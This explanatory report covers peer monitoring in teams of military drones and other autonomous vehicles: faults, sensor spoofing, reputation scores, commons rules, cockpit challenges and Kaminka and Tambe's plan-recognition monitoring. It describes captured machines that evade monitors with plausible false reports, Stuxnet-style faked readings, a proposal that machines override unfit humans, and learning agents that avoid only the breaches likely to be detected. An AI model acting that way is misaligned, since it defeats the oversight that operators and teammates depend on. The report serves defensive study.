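# Detecting and managing aberrant members in teams of unmanned autonomous systems

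## What are these teams, and when is a member's behaviour aberrant?

An unmanned autonomous system is a vehicle with no one aboard that chooses at least some of its own actions. It may be an aircraft, a boat, a ground vehicle or a submersible. Older papers on testing shorten the term to "UAS", which elsewhere usually means unmanned aircraft system. Several such systems make up a team when they share a goal and adjust their actions to one another, with or without people among them. Armed forces want teams largely because single drones need so many people to operate them. Even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The hope is that one person could instead direct many machines.

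But one person cannot watch many machines closely, and an enemy may jam the radio link. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, expected a machine's contact with the rest of its own side to be intermittent and at times impossible. So when a member of the team breaks down or falls under enemy control, the nearest observer is often another machine. In peer monitoring, team members check one another for aberrant behaviour, which is conduct outside what the team's task, rules or orders allow, whatever the cause. A rogue member is one whose aberrant behaviour persists against orders or team rules. The term "rogue" does not imply intention, despite a much-repeated 2023 story about a simulated drone that turned on its operator.

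Suppose five small aircraft are searching a square of moorland, ten kilometres on a side, for a missing vehicle. They split it into five north-south strips, each two kilometres wide, with aircraft 1 in the westernmost and aircraft 5 in the easternmost. Each flies up and down its own strip and broadcasts its position and the ground it has covered. After twenty minutes, aircraft 4 turns east, crosses into aircraft 5's strip and keeps going. The turn alone isn't enough to tell whether anything is wrong. That depends on other facts, the most basic of which is where the strips came from.

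### Who holds the plan

Under central coordination, a control station or a single operator assigns each aircraft its strip. The Pentagon is running a contest, worth up to $100 million, for this kind of software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a tool that would let one operator assign tasks to a mixed fleet of vehicles that were not designed to work together. Monitoring is simple in principle, because the station has the plan and can compare aircraft 4's behaviour with it. If the station or the link fails, the team loses both central planning and monitoring.

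In a leader-based team, one member assigns tasks to the others. Aircraft 1 might hold the map, hand out the strips and collect the reports. *Squads vs Swarms*, a white paper from the British defence technology company Roke, describes a nominated leader that works out which capabilities a mission needs and draws members from a pool of available machines. This arrangement still works if a distant station is lost. But a faulty leader can send every follower to the wrong place, and followers with no other copy of the plan can't check its orders.

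In distributed coordination, no one holds the whole plan. Each aircraft might broadcast how long it would take to fly to an unsearched patch of ground, with the patch going to whichever can get there soonest. Or each might follow a fixed rule, such as heading for the nearest unsearched patch that no neighbour is closer to. Military buyers tend to favour this approach. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reported that the Pentagon is seeking decentralised control for its Swarm Forge project so that the loss of one machine does not bring down the rest. However, the strips now shift as the aircraft fly, so the eastward turn of aircraft 4 may be the allocation rule working as designed. To check, a teammate has to compute, from partial information, what aircraft 4 ought to be doing at that moment.

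Real teams will probably mix these forms. Roke expects that a central authority will set goals and priorities, the vehicles will sort themselves into groups on arrival, and the authority will then confirm or override those groups.

A swarm is a large team whose joint behaviour arises mainly from local rules rather than a central plan, as in flocks of starlings or shoals of fish. Roke adds that its members are interchangeable, so a swarm carries on after losing some of them. The company contrasts this with a "squad", a team of different machines with distinct roles, working alongside people. Roke develops squad software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the distinction matters a good deal for peer monitoring. Members of a swarm can be compared with their neighbours, so if four do one thing and a fifth does another, the fifth stands out.

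In a team with distinct roles, a member may behave differently from the others because its role requires it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an autumn trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent out four ground vehicles together. One vehicle went ahead to scout while three waited behind. Others then moved up to give cover, and the last came over a ridge to assess the result. A monitor that compared each vehicle with the majority would have immediately flagged the scout as aberrant.

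### What is fielded and what is on trial in late 2026

Officials and makers use "swarm" loosely, and most of what they describe is a small team under an operator. In its Swarm Forge project, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asks for at least four aircraft in the air at once. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), issued on 16 March, states that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robotic systems in coordinated masses.

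A live demonstration had already taken place in January at Camp Blanding, Florida. The software company Auterion says in Defense and Munitions that one operator commanded three armed drones, which destroyed three separate targets. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, noted that the targets were inflatable tanks. The CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for a larger trial at the same site on 22–26 June, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026), though RTVI puts the number of companies at 27. Lockheed Martin, which sells the swarm software it tested there, says the software showed both offensive and defensive capabilities.

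RTVI also describes an Auterion demonstration on a farm in Maryland, in which five quadcopters took off and formed a V. The operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone its own part of it. The drones then flew to the tank unaided, holding their aim points and correcting their flight paths, and hit its side one after another. They carried chalk in place of explosive. The demonstration shows little about how the group would cope with a misbehaving member. DefenseScoop's summary of the Swarm Forge call gives the loss of a machine as a reason for decentralised control, but does not mention a machine that stays in the air and misbehaves.

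Ukraine uses small teams of drones in combat, though most of the detail comes from their makers. The Straits Times reports that Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them to strike. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard calls it highly effective against massed assaults. Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, had its first reported success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under one operator, and says it has since tested groups of up to 25. Auterion's chief executive told Bloomberg that drones with his company's technology had made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the strikes involved teams, since a drone can home in on a target by itself. In early 2026, some Ukrainian analysts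 who rejected the more excited claims estimated that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mostly because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to scale up.

The largest machines belong to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Airframer's *U.S. Air Force awards production contracts for CCA development* (2026) describes them as uncrewed aircraft designed to operate alongside crewed fighters, which the Air Force plans to field by 2030. On 17 June the Air Force ordered at least 150 from General Atomics and Anduril, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026) reported that by September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032.

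Both designs have now launched a missile in tests. Anduril's prototype fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target on 15 July, after a human operator authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors that draws on the trade press. General Atomics' aircraft has launched the same missile from its internal bay, Singsit reported on 2 December in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026). These tests of an aircraft and its weapon do not yet show how such aircraft behave as members of a team.

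### Why a member leaves its sector

Aircraft 4 is still heading east over the moor. The simplest explanation is a hardware fault in which one motor has lost power and the aircraft can no longer hold its position against a west wind. Its computers may still be working properly, and the other four aircraft may be receiving accurate reports of its drift.

Software can produce the same track. The cause might be a plain bug in the routine that turns the aircraft at the edge of its strip, or it might be something the aircraft has learned. Kott and Stump point out that an unsuitable action sometimes succeeds anyway, and a learning algorithm may then draw the wrong lesson from it. If aircraft 4 once strayed from its strip and happened to find what it was looking for, straying may have gained weight in its later choices. The Swarm Forge call wants "in-field learning", the ability to adjust confidence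 thresholds and the types of object a system recognises during a mission. Five aircraft that were identical at take-off need not be identical an hour later. (A flaw common to all five is worse in one respect, because then they all go wrong in the same way and none of them stands out.)

An aircraft with wrong sensor data can fly off course while reporting that it is on course. Suppose that the satellite navigation receiver on aircraft 4 gives a position two kilometres too far west. The autopilot corrects for the apparent error by flying east until the reading looks right. Aircraft 4 then broadcasts that it is in the middle of its strip, although it is two kilometres east of there. A teammate that relies on the broadcasts will detect nothing wrong; only one with a camera or radar pointed the right way can detect that the aircraft is not where it reports.

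The bad data may also come from another team member. Kott and Stump note that incoming messages can contain other machines' mistaken observations and conclusions. If aircraft 5 reports a boulder as a vehicle and aircraft 4 goes over to look, aircraft 4 moves oddly because of aircraft 5's error. An enemy can also cause such errors by altering what a camera captures so that a trained recognition system misidentifies it.

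Kott and Stump rank enemy takeover, in which malware runs on a friendly machine, as perhaps the most dangerous case. It differs from a fault because the attacker works to hide it. An attacker in control of aircraft 4 can broadcast a plausible position and a plausible reason for the drift, or even add a false sixth aircraft to the team to support the story.

A member can also follow its orders and still fail at its task because the orders are wrong. If an operator mistypes a coordinate, for example, aircraft 4 may search ground that is of no use to anyone. A member can also appear aberrant when the operator has made no mistake. Kott and Stump expect priorities, objectives and rules of engagement to change rapidly on the battlefield. If a new order reaches aircraft 4 but a gap in radio coverage keeps that order from the rest of the team, aircraft 4 will appear to have abandoned its task even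 though it is the only one following current instructions.

### When leaving the plan is the right thing to do

That last case is not aberrant, and neither are many others like it. For example, the camera on aircraft 4 may have picked up fresh tyre tracks leading east, or aircraft 5 may have gone down and left its strip uncovered. A good human searcher would follow the tracks or cover the strip, and a well-designed machine should do the same.

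The Russian V2U attack drone shows how little can separate aberrant behaviour from sound adaptation. The Straits Times describes a group in which each drone has wings of a different colour, which fixes its place in a queue. Red, for example, takes the most important target and orange the next. If orange sees red miss, it takes over red's target, as its designers intended. But if orange merely loses sight of red, it risks jumping the queue and drawing the drones behind it along. The two manoeuvres may look much the same from outside, since in both cases orange leaves its own target for red's. The switch is sound only if red actually missed, and a third drone further back may be unable to tell whether it did.

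Designers build in such departures on purpose. Auterion says that its Nemyx software automatically has another drone take over when one is lost. The CDAO wants aircraft that work "in a non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same situation need not always produce the same actions, and DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO's list of desired attributes included "adaptive and emergent behaviors". A force that buys machines with these properties can hardly treat every departure from the plan as a fault.

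It is just as easy to mistake an aberrant member for a normal one. Aircraft 2 may fly its strip in perfect lines with a failed camera and report each pass as searched. Its track looks normal, but it is not searching, which is its only task. The presence or absence of a deviation is therefore not enough to show whether a member is aberrant. To judge that, a teammate needs to know what the task was, what information the member had at the time, and what the rules permitted.

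Of these, the rules are the easiest to settle in advance. *Strength in swarms* (2026), the British Army's account of a 2026 warfighting experiment in which British, American and Australian drone swarms shared data, compares setting these rules to giving a soldier orders. A swarm needs clear rules on what it may and may not do before it acts, and the account describes getting three countries to agree on them as a key part of the work. Such rules set limits but leave the swarm free to choose how it acts within them. Roke likewise assumes that a swarm will operate within fixed limits, such as a defined geographical area, so that its behaviour cannot run out of control. On the moor, an aircraft that leaves its strip may well be acting sensibly, but one that leaves the search area without orders gives its teammates much better grounds for suspicion.

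Knowing what is normal for a given teammate is harder. Swarm Forge requires a mix of aircraft and software from several vendors, and Kott and Stump argue that a machine in such a team cannot rely on built-in assumptions about how the others behave. It would have to learn this during the operation, while the others are changing.

### Detecting, diagnosing, responding

Detecting, diagnosing and responding are separate jobs and should not be confused. Detecting means noticing that aircraft 4 is not where its teammates predicted it would be. Diagnosing means finding out why: a weak motor, a false position reading, an intruder, an order the others missed, or tyre tracks that it is following. Responding means choosing what to do. The diagnosis matters because different causes can require opposite responses. If the navigation receiver is at fault, the others can help by sending aircraft 4 its true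 position. If an enemy controls aircraft 4, they should not send it anything useful. If it is following tracks, they should leave it alone and cover its strip. Sometimes a team has to respond before it has a diagnosis, and it should then choose a response that does little damage if the suspicion is wrong.

Detection can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the team flags a healthy member as aberrant, such as aircraft 4 while it is following real tracks. A missed detection occurs when the team fails to flag an aberrant member, such as aircraft 2 as it flies on with its dead camera.

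Suppose the team flies 100 searches, or 500 individual flights, and the aircraft is aberrant in 10 of those flights. In eight of the 10, it leaves its strip. In the other two, it stays inside and fails without obvious signs. Of the 490 healthy flights, 40 also leave their strips, for good reasons. A rule that flags any aircraft outside its strip for more than a minute might flag all 48 of these flights. Forty of the flags, or five in six, would be false alarms, and the rule would still miss the two aberrant aircraft that stayed inside their strips.

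If the rule instead flagged an aircraft only after five minutes outside, it might cut the false alarms from 40 to 15 but catch only six of the 10 aberrant aircraft. Missed detections would double from two to four, and most flags would still be wrong. Healthy flights outnumber aberrant ones by 49 to one, so even a small share of healthy aircraft leaving for good reasons can outnumber the aberrant ones. Waiting longer will not fix that, but better information about why an aircraft left might.

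How long the rule should wait before judging a member aberrant depends on the harm each kind of error would do. If the team drops aircraft 4 when it is healthy, the remaining four must each cover a quarter more ground, and the search takes longer. If the team fails to notice the dead camera on aircraft 2, it marks a fifth of the moor as searched when it hasn't been, and the missing vehicle may be there.

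## What can human groups teach a team of machines about keeping order?

People often have to keep order in groups where nobody in charge can see what every member is doing. Fishers who share a bay and pilots who share a cockpit must judge from partial evidence whether a colleague's odd behaviour is a mistake, a breach of the rules or good sense. Engineers who want machines to check one another have borrowed ideas from such groups, and from plants, bacteria and the immune system.

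### Dove's proposal

Rick Dove, an American systems engineer, was an early advocate of peer monitoring. In 2010 he chaired the security working group of the International Council on Systems Engineering. In *Attacking the Growing System Security Gap*, Dove (2010) describes hackers in China and bomb-making cells in Iraq that work in loose groups, pass on skills and change their methods quickly, while the systems they attack hardly change. He concludes that a defence must at least match these traits, so it should organise itself, adapt to surprises and keep working while damaged.

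Peer monitoring is one of several designs that Dove offers. Peers watch for aberrant behaviour and "tattle or decide locally". If aircraft 5 tattles on aircraft 4, it reports the eastward drift to the operator and waits. This leaves the judgement to a person, but it fails when an enemy jams the link. If aircraft 5 and its neighbours decide locally, they can act without the link, but they have little information to act on. Dove does not say when a team should use each option.

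He did have unmanned systems in mind. The same slides include a diagram from an article he published in 2009. It shows a weapons-testing range that handles single systems and swarms, and according to the caption, each component has internal security "distrustful of other components in general".

Several of his models come from nature. Some bacteria release signalling molecules and light up only when enough of their neighbours are releasing them too, a process known as quorum sensing. A team could copy this threshold by acting against aircraft 4 only after, say, three complaints about it. But a threshold counts complaints without checking where they came from. If aircraft 5 makes a mistake and two others repeat its complaint, the team will respond on the basis of a single mistaken observation.

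The immune system offers a way to find attacks that nobody has seen before. Dove (2014), in *Agile Systems, Agile Systems Engineering, and Self-Organizing Agile Systems Security*, explains that the body shuffles a few sets of gene segments into about a million shapes of detector, and that random additions at the joins raise the number to about a billion. Most will never match anything, but a new infection will probably match one. A machine could likewise generate many tests for odd behaviour in advance instead of keeping a list of known faults. Dove also notes that more detectors mean more false alarms, including attacks on the body's own cells. A team of five aircraft can't absorb such losses as easily as the body can. The body also weeds out many of the detectors that react to its own tissue, which works because the tissue stays much the same. A team that learns during a mission has no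 such stable reference, because its normal behaviour changes.

His closest model for peer monitoring comes from software. Robert Armstrong and Jackson Mayo proposed running several versions of a critical program, each with different weaknesses, and comparing their outputs. A version that disagrees with the others may have been hacked, so the system deletes it and generates a replacement. This method requires all the versions to do the same job, whereas a scout and its escorts do different jobs.

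Dove also points to people who watch on behalf of others. At the Internet Storm Center, hundreds of volunteer experts took shifts going through data from 100,000 subscribers, and acted only after analysis. More than 130,000 people signed up to watch the Texas-Mexico border over the web through 21 cameras. Dove gives no figure for what the watchers caught.

The slides contain no trial of peer monitoring, no measure of what counts as aberrant and no rule for settling a dispute between two peers. Dove openly called his designs "path-finder patterns" rather than common practice. Peer monitoring of unmanned vehicles was far from meeting the standard he quoted in 2014 from The Open Group, an industry standards body. Under its checklist, a pattern should be a "mature, proven solution" that designers have used repeatedly without finding it flawed.

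### Rules that teammates can check

Dove's one line does not specify what the peers should compare behaviour with. Human groups mostly use norms, rules of conduct that members expect one another to follow. The norm of driving on the left, for example, lets a driver predict what strangers will do and gives everyone grounds for complaint when somebody does otherwise.

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1990s. *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) shows how a designer can fix rules in advance for a group of machines, using robots moving about a grid as an example. Under a good traffic law, the robots avoid collisions without negotiating each time. The work is theoretical and assumes the robots obey.

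Designers can try to guarantee that machines obey a rule by making it impossible to break. For example, the autopilots on the moor could reject any waypoint outside the search area. But if an aircraft's navigation receiver is wrong, the aircraft can cross the boundary while its software places it inside, so its teammates still have to check its position.

A disclosure norm might be more useful. It would require an aircraft to broadcast its reason for leaving its strip and its expected return time before it leaves. In the 500 flights from before, 40 healthy aircraft and eight aberrant ones left their strips. Suppose that 36 of the healthy ones and two of the aberrant ones announced their departure. A rule that flags only unannounced departures would then produce 10 flags, six of them correct. Waiting five minutes also caught six aberrant aircraft, but with 15 false alarms instead of four.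 The numbers are invented, but the disclosure norm has a real advantage over waiting because it gives teammates some information about *why* an aircraft left.

But an intruder in control of aircraft 4 can also follow the norm and announce tyre tracks before turning east. The sabotage program Stuxnet used a similar deception to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Dove recounts that it fed normal readings to the monitoring system while making the centrifuges spin outside their limits. It was active only for a short period once a month, so the damage looked like wear. A team that checks only whether its members make the right announcements would miss an attack like this, so it also needs a record of whether past announcements were true.

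### Reputation, and what a score leaves out

People keep such records all the time. We believe a neighbour who has usually been right, and we ask around about a stranger. For machines, the simplest version is a count. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned good and bad reports about a member into a score:

score = (good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2)

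A new member with no history starts at 0.5. If aircraft 4 has 98 good reports and no bad ones, it scores 0.99. If an enemy then takes it over and it earns five bad reports in a row, its score falls only to 0.94, so the team goes on trusting a captured aircraft because it was reliable before its capture. Jøsang and Ismail address this by reducing the weight of old reports. If each report counts for a tenth less every time a new one arrives, aircraft 4 starts at 0.92 and the five bad reports bring it down to 0.58. But five bad reports caused by strong gusts would lower a healthy aircraft's score just as fast.

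Organisations that guard against dishonest employees know a related trap, in which they check a trusted person less, find fewer problems as a result, and then trust that person more. A team of machines would fall into it if it saved fuel or radio time by watching its best-rated members least. The team has to keep doing some checks on every member, whatever its score.

The psychologists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone object to treating trust as a bare count. In their account, one member trusts another *for a particular task*, and the trust rests on separate beliefs about the other's ability, its willingness and the circumstances. In an early version of their model, from the late 1990s, they multiplied the strengths of these beliefs:

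trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

A machine's willingness can only mean whether its software and current orders will lead it to do the task. Suppose that aircraft 4 is in good order but faces a strong wind. Its teammates might put its opportunity at 0.5, its ability at 0.9 and its willingness at 0.95, which gives a trust of about 0.43. If the air is calm but the teammates suspect a takeover, they might put opportunity at 0.95, ability at 0.9 and willingness at 0.5, which gives the same trust. The team should keep all three values because it can't tell from the trust score alone whether the problem is wind or a takeover.

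This is the best idea in the literature on machine reputation, I would say, were it not so hard to carry out.

Somebody has to supply the values 0.5 and 0.95, and a teammate that can observe only an aircraft's drift may be unable to tell whether wind or malware is causing it.

Second-hand reports make this harder. Donaldson, in *Secure UAV network comms*, points out that the radio network between aircraft changes shape as they move, so information keeps taking different routes, and a malicious aircraft can use that network to attack the others. The patent document *Secure distributed system using blockchain for self-policing of autonomous agents* describes a group of devices that observe and evaluate one another. One of its examples is a robot that follows its code correctly but goes astray because somebody has faked its satellite signal. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter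 afterwards, can stop a member from rewriting old evaluations but can't ensure that they were true when first entered. The patent document describes a design and is not evidence that the design works.

### Small penalties first

A poor reputation matters only if it has consequences. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water without a central authority or private ownership. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) identifies eight features of the arrangements that lasted. Two of them are directly relevant to teams of machines. The monitors are members themselves or answer to the members, and a first offence brings only a small penalty, with heavier ones for repeated or serious breaches.

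One of her cases closely resembles the search of the moor. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, listed the good fishing spots along their coast and drew lots for them each September. Every day, each boat moved one spot east, and from January they moved west. A fisher due at a good spot would notice anyone else fishing there. Monitoring therefore took almost no effort, and the fishers met at the local coffeehouse to settle the few breaches. A team of aircraft could rotate its strips in the same way. Each aircraft would then fly over ground that a teammate had just reported as searched, so aircraft 3 might find the missing vehicle in a strip that aircraft 2 had covered with a dead camera.

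Small first penalties make sense because monitors are often wrong and people often have excuses. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a bad week pays a small fine and learns that the neighbours noticed. A team of machines can escalate in the same way. Teammates first request an explanation from aircraft 4, then double-check its reports, then take over some of its work, and cut it off only as a last resort. If aircraft 4 was working properly all along, the first steps do little harm. Gradual escalation suits slow harm, though, because giving a captured aircraft two warnings also gives the attacker time.

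Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles well supported in human communities. The evidence for machines comes from simulation. Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis (2012) wrote several of the principles as formal rules for software agents that shared a common pool of resources. The simulated groups tended to last longer when more of the principles were in place. The simulation did not include flight or enemy radio interference.

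Experiments with people also suggest caution in letting peers punish one another. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) had volunteers in 16 cities play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish others. In some cities, many players punished those who had contributed generously. A faulty or captured machine with the power to penalise others could do the same damage, even without spite. Teams of machines would also need ways to resolve disputes, as Ostrom's communities had.

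### Speaking up in the cockpit

On the lowest step of the ladder, a teammate asks a question. Airlines have learned that even this step can fail. In December 1999 a Korean Air cargo jet took off from London Stansted at night with a faulty attitude indicator on the captain's side. When the captain banked left, his indicator didn't show it. A warning sounded because the two pilots' instruments disagreed, and the flight engineer called out the bank. The first officer, whose own instrument was working, said nothing. The aircraft hit the ground within a minute of take-off, and all four people aboard died.

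This was an extreme case of a common failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that involved crew error, and found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistakes in 31 of them. Crew resource management, which grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop, trains junior members to voice concerns early and plainly, and captains to invite them. Many operators add a two-challenge rule, under which one pilot takes control if the other doesn't adequately answer two challenges.

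Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of such training. Trainees liked it, learned from it and generally behaved better in the cockpit or simulator afterwards, but the studies could not establish that it had reduced accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that a reduction would be hard to show even if the training works well.

Machines could use a similar procedure. If aircraft 5 sees aircraft 4 cross the line, it challenges aircraft 4 to give its position, task and reason. If the answer conflicts with what aircraft 5's camera shows, aircraft 5 challenges again, and after a second bad answer it alerts the rest of the team. Machines have the advantage that fear won't stop them from challenging each other, although a designer can still build in the equivalent of deference, for instance by having followers accept whatever the team leader sends. The Stansted crew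 also had a second, independent instrument in the cockpit, which was right, and a team of machines may lack an equivalent. If aircraft 5 gets its picture of the world from aircraft 4, its challenge is useless because it can't check the answer independently.

The bigger difference is that a first officer who gets an unsatisfactory answer can take the controls, whereas aircraft 5 cannot fly aircraft 4.

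### When the human is the one at fault

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot, now alone, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The descent took about ten minutes. Air traffic controllers saw it and called repeatedly. The captain hammered on the door, which the industry had strengthened after 2001 to keep hijackers out. Near the end, the aircraft's warning system sounded a terrain alarm. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

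Detection worked in this case. While the autopilot correctly carried out a valid command, the captain, the controllers and the aircraft's computers all had signs that something was badly wrong, but none of them could stop it.

William Lawless, who teaches mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, argues from this crash that a machine should be able to override a dysfunctional human. He bases this on a theory of interdependence. In social psychology, two people are interdependent when what each gets out of a situation depends on what the other does. Lawless extends this to whole teams using ideas from physics. In a good team, the members have different roles that fit together, so the team spends little energy on holding itself together and most of it on the task. A dysfunctional member breaks the fit, and the whole team performs worse. A team should therefore judge a member by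 its effect on the others and on the shared task, since the member's own account may be worthless. By the same reasoning, the aircraft, if it counts as a team member, is entitled to act when the co-pilot turns against the task.

Lawless supports the theory mainly with case studies and comparisons of organisations. In one study, he compared citizens' boards that advised on the clean-up of American nuclear sites, and found that a board deciding by majority reached concrete decisions faster than one that sought consensus. We may learn something about committees from this, but a cockpit is a very different setting. The argument for the override proposal is based on accidents, not on a trial in which a machine had to recognise a dysfunctional pilot.

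Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a narrow form of override. The system computes when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not react, rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment, then hands back control. It relies only on that physical check and does not assess the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out in hard turns.

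The strongest evidence against letting a machine override a pilot comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, software on two of these airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. They understood that the aircraft was diving, and the machine was the dysfunctional member. The case for an override therefore depends on how often the machine is right when the two disagree, and the Germanwings crash alone is not enough to establish that. A rule about physical facts, such as refusing to descend into a mountain, is much easier to defend than a general power to decide that a person has become unfit.

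A team of unmanned vehicles faces the same problem when its operator mistypes a coordinate. A vehicle that flags a suspect order for the operator to confirm before following it provides some of the benefit Lawless seeks, and if the order was correct, the operator loses a few seconds.

### What a machine has to lose

An objection to all of these borrowings is that human order rests partly on fear of loss. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of deterrence, a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a fisher can make 100 dollars by taking someone else's spot and gets caught one time in four, the fine has to exceed 400 dollars to deter him.

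Aircraft 4 makes no such calculation. Incentives and reputation have no effect on a failed motor or a dead camera. The attacker behind a captured aircraft does have things to lose, but he cares about the aircraft's standing among its teammates only while that standing is useful to him. Atkinson, in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, argues that autonomous machines can fail in new ways whose symptoms sometimes resemble human mental disorders, but he warns that the analogy is limited. The same caution applies to punishment, since a teammate can only restrict or correct a machine.

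Machines that learn are a partial exception. Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents in a world with poisonous berries, where agents could penalise others for eating forbidden ones. The agents learned both to comply and to enforce. So a penalty can shape a machine's behaviour if its learning process treats the penalty as a negative reward. But this training takes many repetitions, which a team on a mission doesn't get. It may also teach the machine to avoid only the breaches that would be detected.

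But sanctions do more than deter. A court that takes away a dangerous driver's licence protects other people on the road even if the driver feels no remorse. Likewise, lowering aircraft 2's reputation doesn't repair its dead camera, but the team stops counting its strip as searched and sends another aircraft. Sanctions protect the team in this way whatever the member's motives, provided the team restricts the right member.

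This reply seems right, but it means losing the valuable effect of deterrence. When the fishers of Alanya fine one man, the others notice and break the rules less often, but restricting aircraft 2 has no effect on whether the camera on aircraft 3 will fail. A team of machines therefore has to catch each aberrant member separately, and it needs just as much monitoring after it has gained experience of enforcing its rules.

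On the other hand, machines avoid a common problem of human enforcement. Monitoring is tedious and sometimes dangerous, so each person would rather leave it to somebody else, and Ostrom's communities lasted partly because they found ways around that. Aircraft 5 needs no reward for watching aircraft 4, but watching uses fuel and radio time and turns its camera away from the ground it should be searching. Corrections also spread more easily among machines. If the team traces aircraft 4's drift to a bug in the turning routine, an engineer can send the repair to all five aircraft at once, although an attacker who gains control of that channel can also reach all five.

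## How can a machine notice that a teammate is following a different plan?

In the 1990s, Gal Kaminka and Milind Tambe, two computer scientists at the University of Southern California, were writing software pilots for helicopters in a battlefield simulator used for military training. The pilots kept failing in ways that looked absurd to anyone watching. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a mission in which two attack helicopters and a scout flew to a landmark. The attack helicopters were supposed to land there while the scout went ahead to find the enemy. One landed, but the other failed to detect the landmark because of a sensor fault and flew on towards the enemy with the scout.

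In another run, an attack helicopter missed the radio message calling it forward and stayed behind indefinitely while the other two continued the mission. In a third, a helicopter that had not processed its orders hovered over the base after its teammates had left. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of such failure reports, and by their preliminary count, more than 30% involved a breakdown between teammates.

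None of the software pilots detected these breakdowns. Each pilot checked for events that mattered to its own task, such as reaching the landmark, and the checks relied on the sensor or radio that had failed. The software also treated silence from the others as agreement. Constant radio reports were impractical because they would have exposed the team to the enemy and taken up too much capacity, and in some cases the radio had broken down.

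Human observers usually saw the trouble quickly. They could tell that one helicopter should not still be flying after the other had landed, even without knowing why it had landed. Kaminka and Tambe tried to give the pilots the same ability through socially attentive monitoring, in which a member checks whether the right relations still hold between teammates as well as whether its own task is on course. The relations are often easier to check than the task. *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* gives the example of a convoy, where anyone can see that two cars are driving in different directions without knowing the route.

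### Comparing oneself with others

The idea came from social comparison theory, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1954. He proposed that people are driven to evaluate their opinions and abilities, that they compare themselves with others when they have no objective test, and that they compare themselves less with people who differ more from them. For example, a club runner without a stopwatch judges her speed against her clubmates rather than an Olympic champion.

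In *Social Comparison for Failure Detection and Recovery*, Kaminka and Tambe describe software that compares its own plan with a teammate's and scores how strongly any difference suggests a failure. A difference over a plan that the whole team should share gets the maximum score. For individual tasks, the score is higher when the two members have the same role or rank and lower when they do not. An attack helicopter therefore gives more weight to a difference from another attack helicopter than to a difference from a scout.

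The system combined these scores with evidence from two other checks, one for conditions set by the designer and one for long periods of idleness:

alarm level = sum of (importance of each sign × certainty of each sign)

Suppose the alarm threshold is 1, and three signs each have an importance of 1 and a certainty of 0.4. No single sign would raise the alarm, but their combined score of 1.2 would.

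The helicopter left hovering over the base shows how the comparison works for individual tasks. It was flying differently from a teammate with the same role. The designers had built in the assumption that a commander was very unlikely to give two members different orders on purpose, so the helicopter contacted its teammates and commander to check its orders.

### Working out a plan from the outside

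Each software pilot has a tree of plans. The whole mission is at the top. Team plans, such as flying the route or waiting at the landmark, come below it, and individual plans, such as flying low or sitting on the ground, come below those. At any moment, a pilot follows one path down the tree. All members should be on the same team plan, but their individual plans may differ.

A machine can observe only its teammate's actions, so it has to infer the plan behind them, which is called plan recognition. The software marks every plan in its library of known plans that fits the teammate's speed, height and other visible behaviour. It then compares these plans with its own, starting at the top of the plan tree, and flags the first team plan on which the machine and its teammate differ.

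Attack helicopters A and B are on the same mission, so their plans match at the top level. One level down, A has missed the landmark and is flying the route. B has landed, which could mean it is waiting at the landmark or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. A can't tell which, but B isn't flying the route in either case, so the team must have split.

The software then looks for the cause. A's route plan ends when the team reaches the landmark, meets the enemy or receives an order to halt, and A has registered none of these. If B is waiting at the landmark, B must have registered the landmark, because only that event starts the waiting plan. A can now record that the team has reached the landmark, and land.

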